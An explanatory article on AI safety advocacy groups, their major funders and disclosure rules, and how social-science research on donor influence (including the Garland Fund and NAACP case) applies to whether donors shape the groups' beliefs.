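# What AI Safety Advocacy Groups Believe and How Their Donors Affect It

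## The groups, their donors and the question

AI safety advocacy groups try to change laws, company conduct or public opinion to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. They consider the worst of these to be existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some groups ask for audits and reporting rules for the companies that build the most capable systems, while others want those companies to stop building them. Nearly all the groups are nonprofits. Most of their money has come from a handful of wealthy people, many of whom took the danger seriously before the general public had heard of it. Opponents often point to these donors to explain the groups' opinions.

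### What counts as an advocacy group

An organisation that only does research falls outside the definition, even if its researchers are worried about AI. Several groups do both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* lists advocacy alongside technical research and training new researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on mathematics for most of its history and became a campaigning group only around 2023.

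The word "severe" also excludes some AI advocacy. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff separate the AI ethics movement, which grew up around bias, transparency and inequality, from a community that worries about catastrophes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. They warn that this division misdescribes many people, and some of the groups below fit both descriptions. Local campaigns against data centres are also excluded, because they mostly concern electricity, water and land.

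The main groups, oldest first:

- MIRI, in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making a system smarter than people act on human values.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. The Future of Life Institute aims to steer powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks", and it campaigns on nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as AI.
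- Encode began in July 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then 15, started a student campaign against a California ballot measure on algorithms in the justice system. Encode now lobbies for state and federal AI laws, among them California's SB 53, which obliges the leading AI companies to be open about their safety measures.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, dates from 2022 and aims to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. A separate lobbying body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promotes American leadership in AI chips along with safeguards against misuse.
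- PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.
- ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. It works to avert extinction by superintelligence, mainly by talking to politicians; ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little over a year.

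More groups have formed since. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI, founded in 2024, to a quarrel with PauseAI, whose leaders would not allow illegal protest. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. (Transformer is an AI policy news site whose main funder also funds much of the field the site covers.) David Krueger, a Montreal academic, launched Evitable in 2025 to inform and organise the public. Pull the Plug, a British group formed at the end of 2025, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Humans in Control, formed in January 2026, recruits volunteers in states likely to vote early in the 2028 US presidential primaries. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

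### How the field grew

The field began with a small group of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute began working on it. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI later gave rise to the website LessWrong. The rationalist community around that site values explicit and often numerical argument, and it worked out many of the standard arguments about AI risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had corresponded with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade, brought those arguments to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

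Money at this stage came from a few private donors. MIRI's lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. People who warn about AI and people who build it have had ties since the field began. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders and that Thiel became the first investor in the company, which set out to build the technology MIRI feared.

A group of Oxford academics named effective altruism (EA) in 2011. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Over the following years it drew close to the rationalists and became the dominant influence on AI risk philanthropy. Large donors arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, which it used to start a programme of academic grants in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, opened its own AI programme in 2016 and soon became the field's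 main funder. People in its circle disagreed with MIRI. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem was hard but workable. One of them, Dario Amodei, led the safety team at OpenAI and later left to start Anthropic. For most of this period, donors mainly funded technical research.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew more public attention to people who worried about AI. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called for a pause on training any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed it. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. MIRI, whose leaders no longer believed that researchers would solve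 alignment in time, moved much of its effort into speaking to the public. The protests have stayed fairly small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that a London march organised by PauseAI and Pull the Plug in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. A PauseAI protest there the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

Early in 2026 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were the best-known backers of Leading the Future, a $50 million fund that supports candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Safety advocates set up a rival, Public First, and Anthropic pledged it $20 million that February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*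 that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by mid-October. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted only the AI-focused election funds, up to 6 November, and found $44.4 million for the side that wants stricter rules and $27.9 million for the side that wants lighter ones.

The stricter side in that count includes different kinds of groups. One is Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions. Curi calls it an AI safety group, but Gage classes it as populist because it objects to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Totals for "AI safety money" in the 2026 elections therefore depend on how such groups are classified.

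### Who pays

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has historically been the largest source of AI safety grants. It leaves the research and recommendations mainly to a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Few people need to agree for a grant to go through. For example, Open Philanthropy said the judgements behind one grant to MIRI came primarily from three of its staff.

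The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, gets its money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and appoints recommenders who help decide which applicants receive it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had served as a recommender three times, acknowledged in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that there had not been time to seriously investigate every promising application, so relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. Mowshowitz advised other donors not to fund groups that advocate policies the donors think are bad.

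FLI campaigns and also funds other groups. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it spent about $46 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. Tallinn, who has sat on FLI's board since its founding, is also a donor.

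Employees of AI companies are the newest source of donations. thezvi expected in 2025 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to turn their shares into donations, and researchers from AI companies were among the donors to the 2026 campaigns. The groups have different rules about which donations they accept. FLI takes nothing from AI companies, Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives of top AI companies, and Humans in Control accepts gifts from ordinary employees but not from founders or top executives.

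### What each legal form must disclose

How much an outsider can learn about these donors depends on the legal form of the group, and one campaign often uses several.

A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity. Gifts to it are tax-deductible. In return, the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose political candidates. It reports the names of its larger donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, but the public can see those names only if the charity is a private foundation, which is typically funded by one family or company. Private foundations must also list the grants they make, so the public can learn of a foundation's gift even if the recipient doesn't disclose it. Donors who use a donor-advised fund can't be identified this way, because they give to a sponsoring charity and then recommend grants, and only the sponsor's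 name appears.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation that can lobby without limit and do some campaigning. Charities quite commonly set one up alongside themselves, as BCLP's *Possible revisions to section 501(c)(4)* notes. Humans in Control has both forms, so that the 501(c)(4) can fund work with candidates that the charity may not. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit company in Britain. Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020) describes a Treasury rule of May 2020 that lets a 501(c)(4) tell the IRS how much each large donor gave without naming the donor. The group keeps the names in its own files in case the IRS examines it. But if the group itself buys election advertisements, it must identify contributors of more than $200, under a court ruling summarised by the FEC, the federal election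 regulator.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided that it does not coordinate with candidates. According to the FEC, an appeals court removed the limits on donations to such groups by extending the reasoning of *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision on spending that is usually given as the explanation for super PACs. The appeals court reasoned that gifts to groups that only spend independently cannot corrupt anyone, so the government has no ground for capping them. Super PACs must still publish their donors' names.

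The donor a super PAC names, however, may be a 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes an example from spring 2026. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million to its affiliated super PACs. The only donor it had made public was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, who remain anonymous. Six people gave to the super PACs directly and are publicly named, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

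American rules do not cover every group. PauseAI's international body, for one, is a Dutch foundation with Dutch charity status.

### Did the donor cause the agreement?

Groups and donors in this field often hold similar views, but it is hard to tell whether the money caused the similarity. In 2020, for example, Encode, then called Encode Justice, was fighting biased algorithms in California's justice system. It later added catastrophic risk and the loss of human control to its concerns, and in October 2023 it published a joint open letter with FLI. FLI and SFF now appear among its funders. The money may have drawn a student campaign towards its donors' concerns, or the group may have widened its concerns as AI changed and then attracted FLI and SFF. Encode's list of funders, which also includes foundations from outside the AI safety circle, gives neither dates nor amounts, so it is consistent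 with both explanations. Donors can also shape a movement without changing anyone's mind, by deciding which groups can afford to stay open, or because people avoid saying things they think a donor would dislike.

Money and agreement do not always go together, either. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI even though the people around Open Philanthropy were much less pessimistic than MIRI, and ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff nonetheless argue that Open Philanthropy's grants let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Their history makes a good case that the money and the outlook spread together, but it does not compare the groups' beliefs with what they would have believed under other donors, which a causal claim would require.

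Surveys and field studies can show how widely people in the movement share a belief, but not whether the belief came before the grant. The groups' own explanations include reasons that only insiders know, though a group has an interest in looking independent and may not notice a donor's influence. Grant records show when money was given, but they omit applicants whom a funder turned away, and US disclosure rules allow many donors to stay hidden. Gifts from AI companies and their staff are hard to interpret because a wish for safety and a wish for rules that suit the employer can lead to the same donation. The most informative cases are those in which the funding changed first, as when Good Ventures withdrew from some kinds of work in 2024 and 2025, or when the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, lost its funding. These cases are few, and other things were changing at the same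 time. Journalists and political opponents have found connections that the groups had not advertised, but because they were looking for influence, their findings are a poor guide to how common it is.

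## Theory: how donors can shape a movement

Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied how outside money affects movements, most often the American civil rights movement. Four terms help compare their findings. *Selection* means that a donor funds groups that already hold views it likes, so they agree with the donor without having changed their minds. *Influence* means that a group changes what it believes, says or works on because of a donor. A *survival effect* occurs when unfunded groups close, leaving only the views that donors supported visible. A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back views or projects because they expect a donor to dislike them, without being asked to. One grant can involve several of these, as when a donor picks a group that mostly agrees with it and then draws the group closer to its views.

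### Outside money and the start of a movement

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) argued that a movement grows when somebody can gather the money and labour to organise people's discontent. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, whereas most American sociologists of the 1960s and early 1970s explained movements by the grievances of the people who joined them. Some of a movement's money comes from people they called "conscience constituents", who support an organisation without standing to gain from its success. White liberals in the North who backed the civil rights movement in the South are an example.

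McCarthy and Zald also hypothesised that the more spare money sympathisers have, the more organisations will form to act on their wishes, however poor the intended beneficiaries are. Rich supporters attract founders, who see a chance to build a financially viable organisation. They also assumed that an organisation, once it exists, acts as though its main goal were its own survival. As an example of outsiders organising a group, they cite the campaign for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, organised older people only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining.

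McCarthy and Zald's 1977 article illustrates its theory with examples but offers no new data, and they acknowledged relying heavily on American left-wing organisations. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, criticised an earlier version of the theory and argued that mobilisation depends mainly on how well organised a group already is. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison course notes *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a sociologist comments that some of the 1977 hypotheses are clearly wrong and others quite useful.

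The theory fits AI safety imperfectly. An AI catastrophe would harm the donors along with everyone else, so they are not strictly outsiders. But their money came before the cause had a mass following, and McCarthy and Zald would expect it to lead to new groups. The founders of such groups agree with the donor from the start, so nobody has to persuade them.

Jenkins and Craig Eckert later tested whether outside money had started Black protest. According to lecture slides in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), their 1986 study combined newspaper reports of movement events with funding data and found that mobilisation came before the outside money. This counts strongly against the idea that donors started the movement, since any quiet local organising that newspapers missed would mean mobilisation began even earlier. Jenkins and Eckert also argued that foundations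 "channelled" the protest into professional organisations, which rely on paid staff more than on members. The timing supports this claim less well, because foundations may have picked groups that were already professional, and those groups would then have stood out more as protest faded for other reasons.

Radical groups may also affect where donors put their money. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines expanded a 1984 article's argument about "radical flank effects", the ways radicals' actions help or harm moderates. Haines collected figures for the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while that of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups,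 generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that radicals had made white donors more willing to fund moderates, who had themselves once seemed radical.

The data behind this conclusion are poor. Morgan (1990) pointed out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. The income analysis also leaves out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is central to the argument. Public sympathy for civil rights, rather than the radicals, might have raised the moderates' income. If Haines was nonetheless right, a moderate group can owe its grants partly to radicals whom no donor would fund, and a study of only the funded groups would miss that influence.

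### Did the Garland Fund capture the NAACP?

The most detailed case for donor influence concerns the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century. In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and put it into a foundation for radical causes, which became known as the Garland Fund. *The Price of Civil Rights*, a 2019 article by Francis, argues that the Fund used its money to shift the NAACP's focus from fighting lynching and mob violence to fighting school segregation. Francis calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their financial leverage to shape the agenda of organisations that need them.

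Francis read eleven sets of the NAACP's board minutes for each year from 1911 to 1940 and coded how often they dealt with racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence received the most attention every year to 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. Francis then traced the grant through the papers of both organisations. Garland had told the directors not to control the policy of any group they funded, and at first they only responded to applications. In the first round they approved 49 of 320 requests, including one for the NAACP's campaign against lynching. In May 1929 they stopped taking applications and decided to consider only projects sponsored by directors or their committees.

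In 1924, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only Black director, had made the NAACP's priorities clear in five recommendations to the other directors. The campaign against lynching came first and school funding last. But a committee plan of October 1929 set aside only $10,000 of roughly $300,000 for the campaign against lynching. The final plan, in 1930, proposed lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and left out the campaign against racial violence. The directors approved $100,000 for this plan by six votes to five.

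Francis found letters from March 1930 in which Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, pressed Walter White, one of the NAACP's leaders, for a revised proposal for the school campaign. White answered that if Ernst would explain exactly what the Fund wanted, "I will give you what you want", and later sent a draft with the remark "I have no pride of authorship". No foundation or large donor had given to the NAACP before the Fund, so it was hard for the NAACP to refuse. Historians had credited the campaign to the NAACP, partly because White wrote a memorandum that set out the plan.

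These letters are good evidence that the Fund shaped the proposal. They are weaker evidence that it steered the NAACP toward schools, because the passages Francis quotes concern costs and "legalistic" plans, and none of them mentions education. The Fund was also not the only reason the funded work narrowed from four issues to one. The stock market crash reduced the grant, and in 1934 the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, recommended spending what was left on education alone. Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept campaigning for an anti-lynching law in Congress.

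Some scholars would say that the NAACP simply made a sensible move to secure money. Francis replies that this account is incomplete because it ignores how little power Black leaders had to refuse white funders. The disagreement matters less for the definition used here, under which a group that changes its agenda to win a grant has been open to influence, whether or not the change was wise.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt, whose book *The Radical Fund* came out in 2025, does not support Francis's conclusion. In an earlier exchange with Francis, he argued that the NAACP captured the Fund. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt 2022) traces the school campaign to the NAACP's circle. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, asked the Fund in 1924 for money to study inequality in southern schools, and Johnson told Baldwin that better schools would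 help Black workers join the labour movement. Many of the directors distrusted courts, and Baldwin opposed the grant. About 3% of the Fund's spending went to lawsuits, and the NAACP received barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000.

By the time the book appeared, Witt had dropped the claim that the NAACP captured the Fund. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) calls the relationship "neither capture nor cooptation, but instead mutual remaking". The Fund brought Black and labour organisations into contact, and each learned from the other. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) presents the school lawsuits as part of the effort to organise Black workers, whereas Francis thinks they drew resources away from workers' economic rights.

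Some of Witt's evidence nevertheless supports a large role for donors. The committees that reviewed proposals had "near-absolute sway" over grants in their fields, and more and more money went to projects that insiders sponsored. ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund* quotes the book's claims that the money "allowed its directors to put issues on the political agenda" and gave the labour movement a "safe harbor during lean years", which is a survival effect.

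Witt's 3% figure does little to weaken Francis's argument, which depends on how much the grant mattered to the NAACP. It was the largest gift the organisation had ever been offered. A bigger problem for the argument is that Johnson belonged to both the donor and the recipient. Financial dependence alone also does not explain why the NAACP kept up its school campaign for two decades after most of the promised money failed to arrive. The Fund probably influenced what the NAACP worked on in 1930, but it is unclear from the evidence whether the NAACP's leaders would have chosen school lawsuits without it.

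### The same result from different causes

Historians of the Garland Fund have letters from both the fund and its grantees. An outside observer of a movement usually sees only which groups have money and what they now believe, which reveals little about how donors influenced it. Suppose 50 advocacy groups want a pause in AI development and 50 want moderate rules, and a donor who favours moderate rules has enough money to fund 40 groups.

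Under selection, the donor funds 5 pause groups and 35 moderate ones, and no group changes its position. Under influence, the donor funds 20 of each, and 15 of the funded pause groups then adopt the moderate position.

| | Selection | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause groups funded | 5 | 20 |
| Moderate groups funded | 35 | 20 |
| Funded pause groups that change their line | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate share of the 40 funded groups afterwards | 35 (87.5%) | 35 (87.5%) |
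| Pause share of the 60 unfunded groups | 45 (75%) | 30 (50%) |

The funded groups look the same in both cases. Only the unfunded groups differ, because under selection the donor has passed over most of the pause groups. If all 60 unfunded groups then close, a later observer finds 40 groups, 35 of them moderate, and cannot tell which case occurred. Under selection, the movement has gone from half moderate to 87.5% moderate even though no group changed its view.

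Even if every unfunded group stays open, the clue helps only an observer who knows what the groups believed at the start. Suppose 75 groups wanted a pause and 25 wanted moderate rules. A donor who ignored their views and funded two-fifths of each kind would support 30 pause groups and 10 moderate ones. If 25 of those pause groups then switched to moderate rules, the funded groups would be 35 moderate and 5 pause, and the unfunded groups would be 45 pause and 15 moderate. These figures match the selection column, but here they come entirely from influence.

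Chilling is even harder to see. If a group wants a pause but has always asked in public for moderate rules because it hopes for a grant, it looks like a moderate group that the donor happened to choose.

### Evidence that could separate them

Dated records of groups' positions are the most direct evidence for distinguishing selection from influence. In the example, selection predicts that no funded group changed its line after its grant, while influence predicts that 15 of the 20 funded pause groups did. But a change after a grant doesn't prove that the grant caused it, because AI has changed quickly and groups have had other reasons to reconsider. If about 22 of the 30 unfunded pause groups had also moved to the moderate line in the same years, the donor's money would explain none of the change. The record also has to start well before the application, since a group may change its message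 in order to apply. Groups created by a donor's money, which McCarthy and Zald would expect to find, have no earlier position to compare.

Rejected applicants make the best comparison group, because they wanted the same money at the same time. Acceptance rates also show selection directly. If all 100 groups in the example had applied, a donor who selected moderate groups would have accepted 10% of the pause groups and 70% of the moderate ones. If the donor had influenced groups instead, it would have accepted 40% of each. But a donor may turn down a pause group because it is badly run, and acceptance rates leave out groups that expected a refusal and never applied. Francis could give the Garland Fund's numbers only because its papers are in an archive.

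A sudden change in funding reveals most about donor influence when its cause has nothing to do with the recipients' opinions, as with the crash that shrank the NAACP's grant. If groups return to their old line when the money stops, they probably adopted the new one for the money. If they close, the funding was affecting which groups survived. If they keep the new line, the donor's influence remains unclear, because they may have agreed all along or the donor may have persuaded them for good. Neither the Good Ventures withdrawal nor the Center for AI Policy's loss of funding is a clean test, because judgements about the work itself may have contributed.

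Of these kinds of evidence, only testimony is likely to reveal chilling, because chilling leaves no rejected application or change of position. But groups have a reason to deny pressure while they hope for another grant, and to exaggerate it after losing one. Private messages from the time are better evidence than either kind of testimony. For example, White's formal memorandum made the school plan look like the NAACP's own, but the letters to Ernst showed how the memorandum came to be written.

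### Why donors' judgement carries extra weight

The Garland Fund's directors could judge groups by their results. In arguing for the NAACP, they cited its Supreme Court victory for twelve Black men condemned to death in Arkansas, and they judged the NAACP "more effective per dollar spent" than other organisations. A donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has much less evidence to use. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from it afterwards. If it does not happen, nobody can easily tell which grant, if any, helped to prevent it. Environmental donors, by contrast, can measure wildlife, water quality and carbon emissions.

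A good outcome can be weak evidence that a campaign worked. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, and a campaign would cut it to 1% if it works. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% if the campaign is useless and 90% if it works. After ten such years, a donor who began 80% confident in the campaign should be about 82% confident, and a donor who began 20% confident should be about 22% confident. The two donors would still disagree almost as much as they did at the start.

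Donors therefore rely on indirect signs of success, and Campos and Schiff observe that which signs they choose often depends on which paths they consider dangerous. Advocacy groups can at least count the laws they helped to pass. But a donor who wants reporting rules would treat a reporting law as progress, while one who wants a halt might see it as a way for politicians to avoid stronger action.

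Both sides of the dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI relied on guesses about what would have happened without it. Critics argued that the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant perhaps only got it the money slightly earlier, and that the grant might have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm.

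When results are this hard to judge, a group with a sound strategy cannot easily prove to a sceptical donor that it is sound, and a group with a bad strategy may keep its grants because a donor finds it convincing. Even a donor who wants to fund only what works will then find it difficult to avoid choosing groups by their outlook. If a field has several donors with different views, a group that one donor turns down can try another. In AI safety, where Good Ventures has given the most, the judgement of the few people who advise it has affected which groups could hire staff and stay open.

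## Field studies and surveys of shared beliefs

Donors can only choose groups that share their outlook if enough people already hold it. Several researchers have studied how people enter the AI safety community, what they come to believe there and how much they deal with anyone outside it. Most of these studies covered scientists, students and forum users rather than the staff of advocacy groups. Hardly any compared what people believe with who pays them.

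### How people come to share the outlook

The most detailed field study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that several overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a community with clearly defined shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The circles came together through an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas also reach people outside it.

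Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas of the AI safety community's work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, describes their study as an ethnography.

Forums and career advice bring people into AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models and keeps up with safety research on the same forums. According to the study, real people follow roughly this path. The student's friends, reading and choice of career all come from the same community, though nobody asks the student to commit to a set of beliefs.

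Forecasting gives members a common way to talk about the future, in dates and probabilities. Their research papers often circulate on the community's own forums, which Campos and Schiff note have no formal peer review. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the community thinks are important.

Donors' role is easiest to see in the prizes they have offered. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI. It also offered prizes for entries that proved informative to a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 to six entries in its own contest for ideas that might change its views on AI risk and on how soon advanced AI would arrive, according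 to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

A donor who wanted only to confirm its views would not hold such contests, but the contests could still narrow the debate because the donor chose both the questions and the judges.

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study was meant to show how Bankman-Fried's fortune would affect the Berkeley community, which Ahmed had known as tightly knit but outside the mainstream. Some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do safety research. According to Ahmed, the professors saw these as ordinary grants and did not look into the ideas behind them. If so, the fund influenced what some people worked on without changing what they believed.

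In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and the prizes were unlikely ever to be paid. This was a rare chance to see what happens when a large donor disappears for reasons unrelated to its grantees' opinions. When Ahmed's team began, it had asked why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that the community was bigger than ever, so few of its members can have held their views for FTX's money. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and Open Philanthropy was still giving, so the growth doesn't prove that the community could have managed without rich donors.

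Some people join effective altruism for reasons other than belief. In an interview, Ahmed recalled repeatedly meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Ahmed also recalled forum posts that advised members to play down a project's links with effective altruism. These recollections don't show how common either practice is, but if members often play down such links, outsiders will tend to underestimate how many projects come from the same community.

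An ethnography like this one can show how a community teaches newcomers to think, but not how many members hold a given belief. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study parallel communities in depth. Most academic disciplines have their own jargon, career ladders and prizes, so it is hard to say without a comparison whether AI safety binds its members more tightly than economics does.

The notes for a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and driven partly by American fear of China. This description goes further than the field study can support. People who talk mostly to each other may well make each other more anxious, but AI has also advanced quickly, and that would worry them anyway.

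### A shared culture and its quarrels

Campos and Schiff trace the community's way of thinking to three movements. The earliest was transhumanism, which welcomes the use of technology to take people beyond human limits. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, much of the transhumanist circle became the rationalist community, and effective altruism then added an interest in evidence-based giving. The resulting culture values inconvenient truths and strict standards of argument, and favors calculation, even on ethical questions.

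In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff attribute this charge partly to the rationalists' influence. They also report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had a background in technical AI research. These two organisations nonetheless supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Researchers still use their terms "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's tendency to let people correct it).

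But members of this supposed monoculture disagree about a lot. Some think OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks more seriously than rivals such as Meta do, while others blame those two companies most for speeding up AI. Some want to improve language models until they can do safety research themselves, while others expect that plan to fail or backfire and want a pause in AI development. The camps share the premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they argue about it in the same way.

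Donors had a reason to choose applicants by outlook even before there were results to judge. Campos and Schiff point out that the field's early leaders had to decide whom to fund without the usual signs of credibility, because no university offered a degree in the subject and nobody had a record of success. These leaders paid for online courses, forums and training schemes, including SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. For funders with so little to go on, an applicant's fluency in the field's shared way of arguing would be one of the few available signs of competence.

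The training schemes now have far more applicants than places. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its funding comes from a small, tight-knit group of donors close to effective altruism. In the same article, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take on someone already known. Hiring this way puts newcomers who learned the field elsewhere at a disadvantage, whatever the donors prefer.

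In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Researchers in this field try to work out how a model computes its answers from its internal parts. Hendrycks attributed the enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. The field's popularity may also have other causes. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, have written half-jokingly that students need advisors, funders need recipients and "there is free pizza".

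Readers objected that the article had overstated the field's isolation. One wrote in the comments on Transformer that most MATS scholars publish at a main academic conference, and that people behind the two most widely read opposing forecasts of 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, had worked closely together. The same reader thought the criticism applied much less, if at all, to AI governance research. Governance research is the part of the field closest to advocacy, and none of the studies of shared culture examines it separately.

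### The TESCREAL argument

A much harsher account treats the shared culture as an ideology with an ugly pedigree. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which appeared in the same issue of First Monday as Ahmed's study, Gebru and Torres argue that seven overlapping movements produced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and a leading critic of large AI companies, and Émile Torres is a philosopher. Their acronym stands for:

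- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects a sudden leap to superhuman machines
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through the universe
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres told Hendrix that the pursuit of profit explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had moved in these circles before they started the company, and Torres says the same circles influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the racism, classism and ableism of that tradition survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies escape responsibility for the harm they do. They want engineers to build systems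 for defined tasks, arguing that nobody can write a safety protocol for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

Torres also argues that longtermist writers often count any event that stops humanity from reaching a technologically transformed future as an existential catastrophe, and that they may include "post-human" descendants in "humanity". By these definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear within a decade without human extinction occurring. Members of the public who support a campaign against "existential risk" may therefore mean something quite different by the term than the philosopher who defined it.

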